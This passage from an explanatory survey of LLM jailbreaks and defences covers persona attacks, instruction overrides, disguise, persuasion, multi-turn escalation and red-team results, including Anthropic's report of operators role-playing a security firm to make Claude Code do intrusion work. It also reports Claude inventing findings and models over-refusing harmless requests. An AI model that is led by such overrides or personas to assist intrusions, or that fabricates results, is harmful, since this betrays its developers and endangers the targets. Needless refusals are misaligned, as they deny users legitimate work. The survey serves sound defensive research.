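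Models also drifted from the assistant persona without an attacker. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to it when helping with code or editing, but drifted when a user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. How far a reply was from the persona depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on how far the model had already drifted.

Lu and colleagues then limited the drift by a method they call activation capping. At selected layers, the software replaces the activation vector h with

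h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies towards the assistant and τ is a threshold. If h is already at or above the threshold, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it falls short by 3 units, the software adds 3 units in the assistant's direction (taking v to have length 1). The best threshold was close to the assistant's own average position. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

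At the rates given above, a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks working. The researchers chose the settings based on results from these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works. None of the four ability tests involved writing or acting a character, the legitimate use that this kind of cap seems most likely to impair.

### Training models to ignore the persona

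Instead of holding the model near one character, Li and colleagues let it play any character and try to make its safety decisions the same in all of them. For every harmful request q and persona p, they want

π(safe reply | p, q) ≈ π(safe reply | q).

A villain may refuse in a villain's voice, but should refuse whatever the model would refuse without a costume. Since most models already handle plain harmful requests well, the model's own behaviour without a persona can serve as the teacher. The training loss is

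L = L_DPO + α L_SFT + λ E_{p,q} [ KL( π(· | q) ‖ π(· | p, q) ) ].

The DPO term rewards safe replies over harmful ones, and the fine-tuning term uses harmless material to preserve ordinary helpfulness. The last term, which is new, penalises any difference between the model's predictions with and without the persona. The coefficients α and λ weight the terms. Each training update holds fixed the predictions without the persona, π(· | q). Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by making its plain replies as unsafe as its replies in character.

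An automated attacker generates the personas. In each round, it searches for personas that defeat the current model, using another language model to vary and combine descriptions. It also credits a persona for the success of its descendants, so that a promising line survives a weak generation. The defender then trains on these personas, and the attacker starts again on the updated model. Li and colleagues call this adversarial self-play. On one set of malicious instructions, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to none when asked directly and to 99% when the request came with an evolved persona.

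To test the defence, the researchers used different personas, evolved by an older method on a different model:

| Average result | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona attacks that succeeded | 60.1% | 5.4% | 30.2% | 5.2% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 17.9% |
| General ability score | 65.0% | 62.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% |

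Scores for benign role-play barely changed in Qwen and fell slightly in Llama, so the models could still play roles. However, they refused more harmless requests. The highest remaining attack rates, 17.6% for Qwen and 13.3% for Llama, were on the test set based on the forum prompts. Many of those prompts also use methods other than a persona, which a defence against personas may not stop.

Training on many persona attacks accounted for most of the drop in attack success, even though the method is named for its new consistency term. When Li and colleagues removed that term from the loss and trained on the same persona data with the other two terms, attack success fell to 9.9% for Qwen and 7.2% for Llama. Adding the consistency term roughly halved the remaining attack success for Qwen and made a smaller difference for Llama.

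The objective is also limited because it assumes that q is harmful no matter who asks. That holds for a request to DAN or to a character in a novel. But probing a company's server for weaknesses is legitimate for a tester with permission and a crime for an intruder, so a model that ignored the claimed role altogether would have to refuse both or help both.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented misuse of a professional claim. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government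 agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse such work. According to Anthropic, "the key was role-play", with the operators claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that Claude was helping with defensive testing. In its shorter summary, Anthropic says they told Claude that it was an employee of the firm. The operators also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and hid the wider purpose from Claude. It is therefore hard to say how much the false identity achieved by itself, since a request to check whether a password works needs less justification than a request to steal from a ministry.

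Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. Claude also invented some findings, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The activity went on long enough to set off Anthropic's detection systems, and the company banned the accounts over the following ten days.

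Outsiders questioned the evidence and the degree of autonomy more than the jailbreak. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces that help other defenders look for the same intruder) and that the attack used standard techniques for which detections already existed. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately. He also said that building the framework around Claude had taken a lot of human work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that without the prompts, code samples and failures, outsiders could not tell how often people had intervened. Tiffany Saade of Cisco found it odd that a Chinese state group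 would use a closely monitored American model, and wondered whether the group wanted to be noticed.

In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, doubted the 90% figure but accepted that the attackers had got past the restrictions mainly by presenting malicious tasks as penetration tests and dividing them up. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, was more skeptical of this explanation. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him as refusing to believe that these models comply with attackers in ways they do not for anyone else. His complaint has some merit, since honest testers do meet refusals and outsiders cannot test the claimed identity without the prompts.

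Anthropic has since added detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It also describes how the group moved from a flaw in a public web server to stolen credentials and then through a victim's cloud systems. All three authors write for Anthropic, so the report is not independent confirmation. The evidence that the group used a false professional identity therefore still comes from the company's records, though most of the critics found it plausible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the campaign's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigates, from state services to individuals. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a criminal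 seller also used the persona of a legitimate auditor.

### Why defenders can't ban the frame

Novelists, game players and teachers ask models to play characters, and security testers routinely ask for help with attacks. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A filter that blocked everything in that region would block many harmless users. Wei and colleagues saw a small example of this problem in Claude v1.3, which refused even a harmless role-play question.

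A developer can judge an answer framed as fiction by what it would let a reader do. A thriller can include a poisoner without a usable recipe, and a usable recipe is still harmful inside a thriller. Persona-invariant training aims for roughly this behaviour. Cases where a writer wants realistic technical detail are still hard, but a model can usually write the story without it.

Judging the content helps much less when a user claims a professional role, because an honest tester and an intruder may need the same output. The useful evidence is mostly outside the prompt. Guru and colleagues describe two measures on Anthropic's most capable models. Automatic safeguards block some activities outright, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. For work that both attackers and defenders do, a verification programme lets defensive practitioners continue after the company has checked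 them. These measures make a false claim in a prompt less useful to an attacker, but they delay real testers who haven't yet applied for verification. Verifying a person also doesn't show that the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test, so the company still has to watch what verified users do.

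## Instruction-override attacks

In an instruction-override attack, the attacker claims to cancel, replace or outrank the model's earlier instructions. A role-play attacker instead leaves the rules in place and invents a character they don't bind. An override can work because of how the model receives its instructions.

### One sequence of tokens

The prompt in a working product often contains more than a system prompt and a question. *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a support assistant. It starts with the developer's rules, such as being polite and not making up answers, followed by the user's instruction, two solved examples, the text to work on and some retrieved documents. The software turns all of this, including the tags that mark where each message starts, into one sequence of tokens, and the model has to learn from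 training which parts to obey. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out, models learn to give text more influence when it has a privileged label, so an application that mislabels untrusted text has a security flaw.

Security engineers often compare this problem with SQL injection, a flaw in applications that use SQL, a language for querying databases. If a website looks up customers by pasting a visitor's text into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the query does, and perhaps get every customer's record. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer gives the database a query with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. This fixes the query's structure, so the database can only use the text as a value to look up, even if it looks like code.

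In a prompt injection attack, a model takes untrusted text as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing this attack to SQL injection is dangerous because language models have no equivalent of the remedy for SQL injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a developer can make sure that certain text is only ever treated as data. A language model only predicts the next token, and any token in the prompt can affect the prediction. Tags and training can make the model less likely to act on some of the text, but they can't guarantee that it won't. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection.

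The comparison also fails in a way that matters more for jailbreaks. A database loses nothing by treating a name in a web form as data, because the name is never supposed to be an instruction, but a chatbot user's message is supposed to contain instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot, which should switch to Spanish if a customer asks but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar. Both requests come from the same person in the same part of the prompt, so even a perfect barrier between the developer's text and the user's would leave the model to work out which of the user's instructions to follow.

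David C recommends using ordinary code to limit the damage. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to sensitive tools. This helps against prompt injection, but less so when the harmful result of a jailbreak is the text of the answer, because a chatbot must be able to write text.

### Three forms of override

The simplest override is an instruction to disregard what came before. The AI Incident Database's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) reproduces an early example that Riley Goodside published in September 2022. Goodside asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt.

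Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks worked. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and put an attack where the user's text would go. They tested what they called goal hijacking (making the model print a chosen sentence) and prompt leaking (making it reveal the application's own instructions). They varied the wording, the target sentence, the model, and the separator characters between the application's text and the attack.

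Hijacking succeeded on text-davinci-002, the most vulnerable model, 58.6% of the time when the target was a hostile sentence and 70% of the time when it was harmless. The best leaking attack succeeded 23.6% of the time. Separators raised the hijacking success rate from 43.6% to as much as 58.6%, which suggests that GPT-3 treated a visible break as the start of new instructions.

Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable, but their conclusion rests mostly on text-davinci-002. Of the other four models, the smallest had an attack success rate of 13.8%, and the remaining three were between 24% and 31%, with no steady rise. A model that is better at following instructions may well follow an attacker's too, but five models are too few to establish a trend. The results are also more about prompt injection than jailbreaks, since the attacks mostly diverted GPT-3 from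 a task and did not have to overcome a refusal.

In a second form of override, the attacker imitates a higher authority. The attacker might include a notice that safe mode is off, or announce an upgrade with new rules. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists forged system messages, rewritten policies and invented earlier assistant turns among its attack types. Some attackers format their text like a program's configuration file. No program reads these settings, but pretraining data contains many such files, and the model may continue as if the settings applied. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tag, which would help to explain why this works.

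The third form restricts the model's reply. The attacker might specify how it must begin, forbid common refusal phrases, or require a format that leaves no room for a refusal. These restrictions exploit both competing objectives and shallow safety training, and attackers often combine them with one of the other forms.

Wallace and colleagues note that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with any earlier instruction, because the model's safety behaviour comes from training, not text in the prompt. If the system prompt is empty, an order to disregard it cancels nothing. The order may still make a harmful answer more likely, as other changes of wording do. But a defence that ranks instructions helps most directly when the developer has written the safety rules into the prompt.

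### Training models to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system message ranks above the user's messages, and the user's messages rank above anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones.

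"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, it split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to give the reply it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the target was the reply the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. If that left nothing sensible to do, as when a user's message only told the model to become DAN, the target was a refusal.

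Tasks such as translation and summarising needed a stricter approach, because the model should not follow any instruction inside the text. To produce training examples, the researchers added a system message telling the model to treat instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to discard replies in which the attack still worked. They then deleted the added message before training on the remaining replies, a step OpenAI also used in deliberative alignment.

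The comparison model had the same training without the hierarchy examples. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks out of the hierarchy training, but resistance to them still improved by more than 30%. Scores on general abilities were comparable, but the hierarchy-trained model more often refused harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks or asked about its system message. Describing the ranking in a system message, without the training, gave much less protection.

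### A conflict about language

OpenAI has since put developers' messages at a separate level, below system messages from OpenAI itself. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting order, system > developer > user > tool, as a rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then

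Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ have any reply in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role narrows the choice of replies, unless that would leave none, in which case the model disregards the role's conflicting instructions.

Suppose that a travel site's system message tells the model to reply only in English, and a user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan, in French. No reply can be entirely in English and entirely in French, so the request for French drops out. The topic doesn't conflict with anything, and the right reply is a post about Japan in English. (Read literally, the rule would discard the topic as well, because Cᵢ combines everything that a role asks for. It gives sensible results only when applied to one instruction at a time.)

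Suppose the user adds that the site's owner has withdrawn the English-only rule. The right reply stays the same, because this claim also comes from the user and has no more authority than the request for French. If the system message had not mentioned language, the request would have been compatible with it, and the model should have written the post in French.

A model without a learned ranking has the same two demands in its prompt but no consistent way to choose between them. It might write in French because that request came last or stood next to the task, write in English by default, or give both versions and satisfy neither instruction. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested almost exactly this conflict. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B always followed the user's choice of language. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on the hierarchy, did best on such conflicts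 but were still inconsistent.

### OpenAI's newer training

Hierarchy training can teach a model the wrong behavior. As OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains, a model may fail a task because the instructions are complicated, not because it misjudged their priority. A judge model may also reward the wrong reply, and the model being trained may learn to get a high score by refusing everything.

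Guo and colleagues built their training set from simple rules that a short Python program can check, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN. For each rule, an attacker model without safety training writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model in training break the rule. The attacker tries the message on the current version of that model, checks whether the attack worked, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The model in training then has to answer the final message. Some tasks instead contain a harmless request that looks forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure.

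The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The training tasks included no jailbreaks, since a Python program can't reliably grade them. But when the researchers put a safety policy in the system message, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. They suggest that the policy turns a harmful request into a conflict between a user's instruction and a higher-ranked one, the kind of conflict the model had practised on.

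They also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success, and let them refine their attempts:

| Model | Attempts per task | Tasks on which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% |
| After hierarchy training | 52.4 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor checking replies | 43.1 | 7.1% |

This is stronger evidence than a fixed list of old attacks, because the attackers could respond to each failure. But the tasks were the simple ones from the training set, so the table doesn't show how often people could obtain dangerous information. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker model against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept climbing during training, though a monitor slowed the increase.

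Scores on science and mathematics hardly changed. In ordinary chat, the share of replies that judges preferred to those of the older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for user preference fell from 46% to 40%. OpenAI's summary lists these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", although both chat scores fell. Without the tasks that penalised needless refusals, robustness was slightly higher, but the helpfulness score on safety-related requests was 61% instead of 77%.

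Other groups have trained open models with similar aims. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason about which instruction has priority improved results on conflicting instructions by about 20 percentage points and cut the success of jailbreaks and prompt injections by up to 20 points. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training loss depend on how serious a violation is.

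### Do models respect the ranking?

Geng and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on pairs of instructions that can't both be followed, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50. They combined six such pairs with 100 everyday writing tasks, using each instruction in a pair as the system's rule once per task, which gave 1,200 cases. A program checked the replies.

The models followed a single instruction 75% to 91% of the time. When instructions conflicted, they obeyed the system's rule far less often, averaging from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. Stressing in the system message that the model must always follow the rule helped somewhat, but the best result was only 63.8%, for GPT-4o. The models also had fixed biases. For instance, all six were biased towards lower-case text over capitals, whichever the system's rule required. Stating which instruction had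 priority worked about as well in the user's message as in the system message, which suggests that the system message had little special authority.

The low scores show that the ranking was weak even when breaking it gave the user nothing forbidden. They don't measure vulnerability to jailbreaks, because nobody was attacking the models in this test, and a user who asks for a short answer is doing nothing wrong.

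Newer models do much better on average, although they vary widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, covering reply format, permitted topics, confidential information and the use of tools. The authors work for HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Average compliance was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6% when text from a tool contradicted the user. These are some of the results:

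| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A model can resist a user's overrides fairly well and still follow instructions planted in a document, as Grok did. Resistance also depended on the type of instruction. When text from a tool included an instruction to change the language of the reply, the models kept to the right language only 45.9% of the time, but they resisted 94% of attempts to make them close other customers' support tickets.

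Developers can improve these results by adding an instruction to the system message to ignore attempts to override it. On a matched set of direct conflicts, this raised average compliance with the system message from 78.3% to 93.2%, and Qwen 3 235B's compliance from 33.1% to 70.6%. When McCauley and colleagues also prescribed the exact refusal to give, the average fell to 85.0%. They counted a reply as a failure if it kept the rule but didn't give the prescribed refusal, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded.

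Another 2026 test had less favourable results. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026) wrote the competing instructions in six languages and tested 13 models on nearly 79,000 cases. They divided each model's score on a task with conflicting instructions by its score on the same task without the conflict, so that a model that translates poorly, for example, wouldn't look disobedient. GPT-5 kept more than 95% of its performance in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71% when the higher-ranked instruction was in English, but only 56% to 60% when it was in another language. Lower-ranked instructions were also usually hardest to override when they were in English. An attacker might therefore gain an advantage by choosing the right language, without disguising the request.

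The two tests differ on which conflicts are harder. Moon and colleagues found compliance lowest when users contradicted the system message, at 45% on average, while McCauley and colleagues found that models handled these conflicts better than those involving tools. Eight of the 13 models in the multilingual test were open models, most of them small, which explains some of the gap in compliance rates. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in both tests and scored above 90% on both kinds of conflict in *IH-Benchmark*. A compliance figure therefore depends heavily on the tasks and scoring used.

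A model's activations may help explain why the ranking fails. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models and found that some tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user, and some were barely affected by which channel an instruction came through. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but a simple classifier could predict from its activations which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those activations raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The test covered only four conflicts over format and style, so the adjustment might not work in conflicts over safety.

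### Marking data inside the model

Developers can also try to help the model tell instructions from data. The easiest methods change the text, for example by putting special markers around outside material or repeating the developer's instruction after it. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the instruction made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its abilities. After hierarchy training, extra measures of this kind reduced its abilities more and added little robustness. An attacker may also be able to imitate the markers.

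Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed the model's input layer instead. A language model starts by replacing each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Normally a word has the same embedding whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. With ASIDE, the software rotates the embedding of every token that arrives as data. It takes the numbers in pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a), so that the embedding (a, b, c, d, …) becomes

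(−b, a, −d, c, …).

The new list is as long as the old one and at right angles to it, since −ab + ba = 0 for each pair. Each word therefore has two versions, which the model can tell apart from the first layer onwards. The software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, so nothing an attacker writes in a document can undo the rotation.

The researchers fine-tuned several open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and no attacks. To measure how well the models separated instructions from data, they placed an unrelated instruction in one or the other. A model scored well if it followed that instruction when it appeared among the instructions but not when it appeared in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over models that had only markers and an explanatory prompt, with little change in general usefulness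 for most models. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to data embeddings, did not consistently improve the score.

The success rate of attacks hidden in data, averaged over the models, also fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set. These are large reductions for a change that involved no safety training, but more than a quarter of the harder attacks still worked. A parameterised query completely stops the equivalent attack on a database because the database cannot run a value as code, whereas a model with rotated embeddings still has to learn what the rotation means.

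The method also requires knowing in advance which text is data. This is easy for an email assistant, where the emails are always data, but Zverev and colleagues exclude general-purpose chatbots from their scope. More rotations could mark more ranks, such as developer and user, but they did not test this. Even then, the marks would only help the model recognise that an override came from the user. If a user asks for something harmful and no higher-ranked text forbids it, there is no conflict between ranks, and the model's response depends on its safety training.

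## Disguise, persuasion and gradual escalation

An attacker may change how a request is written, add a reason for granting it, or control what the model reads before the request. Many jailbreaks use these methods without a character or a claim to outrank the developer.

### Disguise

Attackers disguise a request by changing the form of the text while keeping it readable to the model. *SoK: Taxonomy and Evaluation of Prompt Security in Large Language Models* (Hong, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of disguise: altered characters (typos or look-alike letters), encodings and ciphers, other languages, and program code or markup. Attackers also replace sensitive words with synonyms or euphemisms.

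Disguise exploits mismatched generalisation, often through languages with little text online. It also exploits any difference in ability between the model and the filter in front of it. For example, a capable model may easily decode a cipher that hides forbidden words from a keyword filter.

A defender has to recover the meaning before judging it, for instance by translating the message. Some disguises are conspicuous and need no decoding. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text of n tokens:

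perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Scrambled text usually has high perplexity, so a filter can block it, but a fluent paraphrase looks like ordinary prose. Odd-looking messages are also often innocent, because people paste code, make typos and write in less common languages such as Welsh. Defenders can also check the model's answer, as Peláez-González and colleagues point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. The answer may be in plain language even if the request was not.

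### Persuasion

An attacker using persuasion can leave the request in plain language and add a reason to grant it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) condenses an earlier list of forty persuasion techniques into six groups: appealing to logic or evidence, citing an authority, playing on emotion or past cooperation, repeating the request, claiming urgency, and making threats.

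Giarrusso and colleagues attribute the effect to training on human conversations, from which models learn patterns of social influence. Peláez-González and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. They class persuasion under competing objectives, because a sympathetic reason makes helping seem more important.

As with fiction, a defender can often ignore the reason a user gives and judge what the answer would let someone do. This doesn't work when the right response depends on the reason, for example when a user who claims to be a pharmacist asks about a lethal dose.

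### Splitting, escalation and long runs of examples

Attackers can also pursue an aim over several messages. Hong and colleagues distinguish two ways. In a multi-turn contextual attack, each question looks harmless and only the combined answers are dangerous. In gradual escalation, each request goes slightly further than the last. The best-known example of escalation is Crescendo. An attacker can also split a request into fragments within one message and have the model put them together.

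*THRD* (2026) describes multi-turn attacks as a gradual accumulation of partial compliance. *MT-JailBench* (2026) cites a comparison with the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one. This can work on a model without a human sense of commitment because its earlier replies are part of the text it is continuing. A series of cooperative replies may therefore make another more likely, much as an agreeable opening does within a single answer. The history may not always matter so much, though. Lu and colleagues found that drift from the assistant persona depended mostly on the user's latest message.

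Suppose a filter gives each message m a risk score s(m) and blocks any message that scores above a threshold τ. An attack spread over n messages gets through whenever

max( s(m₁), …, s(mₙ) ) ≤ τ,

however harmful the conversation is as a whole. A defender therefore needs to score the messages together, along with the model's replies. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. It cites a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, who exploited the flow of conversation in ways that single-turn automated attacks did not.

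Some defences keep a running total of risk across the turns of a conversation. But a long, legitimate conversation about toxicology could also reach a high total, and an attacker can reset the total by starting a new conversation. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign divided their work into tasks that each looked legitimate, so a defender may also need to connect activity across conversations.

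In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by the attacker's own request. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples without any change to its weights. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) says the long history biases the model towards compliance. Newer models can read longer prompts, so attackers can include more examples. Peláez-González and colleagues report that even a few examples can work when their subject differs from that of the final request. They suggest extracting the examples and checking whether they are harmful. This should be easier than spotting gradual escalation, where the early messages may be innocent, but the detector has to read the whole prompt.

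### Cisco's multi-turn tests

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on an experiment in which Cisco researchers reportedly steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their safeguards within five turns. The headline also gives a success rate of 88%, which matches the highest figure in a report Cisco published in May. That figure is for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and covers many kinds of request. The headline's 88% is probably not a success rate for any of the three chatbots.

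For the May report, Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They reached the models through the interfaces that companies provide for programmers, without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The researchers also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. These are some of the attack success rates:

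| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Across all 15 models, single-turn rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%. Conley and Chang conclude that a model's resistance to single prompts doesn't reliably predict its resistance to a persistent attacker. The table supports this as practical advice, since a buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would rank the models quite differently from one who saw the multi-turn rates.

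These results are weaker evidence about the effect of the extra turns. All three Amazon models resisted attacks much better in the multi-turn test, even though an attacker with several turns could always open with the single-turn prompt. Their improvement must come from another difference between the tests, such as harder requests or a different way of counting attempts, and that difference may also have affected the other models' results.

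The comparison of attack strategies avoids this problem because it uses only the multi-turn test. Averaged over the models, role-play was the most successful of the five strategies, at 29.89%, and Crescendo the least, at 20.04%. Within each strategy, success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Turning on reasoning halved the multi-turn rate for Grok.

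Cisco sells products for protecting AI systems, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. Its researchers chose some of the prompts because they had high success rates, and they don't explain how much of the scoring people did and how much software did. Conley and Chang warn that the rates don't describe finished products or how often attacks succeed in the real world. An earlier Cisco study of eight models with downloadable weights had similar results, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and up to 92.78% of the time on Mistral Large-2.

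### The red-teaming challenge in Rome

Unlike Cisco's researchers, who chose the strategies in advance, Giarrusso and colleagues let people attack a model however they liked and then classified what they did. The 48 participants, students in a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome, each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model developed at the university for Italian and English. The researchers divided them into groups and gave them tasks from a set of nine. Some tasks were to make the model show gender or ethnic bias, violate privacy, give information that could cause physical or other harm, or state falsehoods. The others were to make it break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, or reveal a hidden word or parts of the prompt.

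The challenge produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three attacking messages each. The attack succeeded in 185 of them (13.6%). The researchers labelled each conversation by hand with every technique it contained. They built the labels by combining earlier classifications and revising the result to fit the attacks they saw. The taxonomy has three levels, with seven families at the top.

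The privilege escalation family covers claims to a special mode or administrator rights. Goal conflict covers orders to ignore earlier instructions, requirements to begin the reply with certain words, and bans on refusing. Cognitive overload includes distracting tasks, very long prompts and requests split into fragments. Data poisoning usually means tampering with a model's training data, but here it covers gradual escalation, many-shot attacks and false premises planted in the conversation.

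| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
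| *No technique* | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The last two rows are outside the seven families. Automatic attacks used trigger text that software had found in earlier research, and the "no technique" row covers plain requests. Most families did clearly better than plain requests, but the gap for encoding and obfuscation is small enough to be due to chance. Minerva may have been too weak to read some of the disguises, as GPT-3.5 was in Wei and colleagues' tests.

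The ranking of the families is less reliable. Participants chose techniques to suit their tasks, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Attempts to break the arbitrary rule succeeded 48% of the time, so any family participants often used for that task looks stronger than it is.

Under the finer labels, people who used only one technique most often chose a harmless-sounding context such as academic research (51 conversations), followed by short trigger phrases (41) and gradual escalation (36). Trigger phrases and escalation each succeeded 12 times (29% and 33%). The harmless context was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. Combined attacks most often included role-play (331 uses), followed by orders to ignore the context (244) and harmless contexts (240). Prefix injection, which includes prescribing how the answer must begin, succeeded 31.1% of the time.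 DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 attempts.

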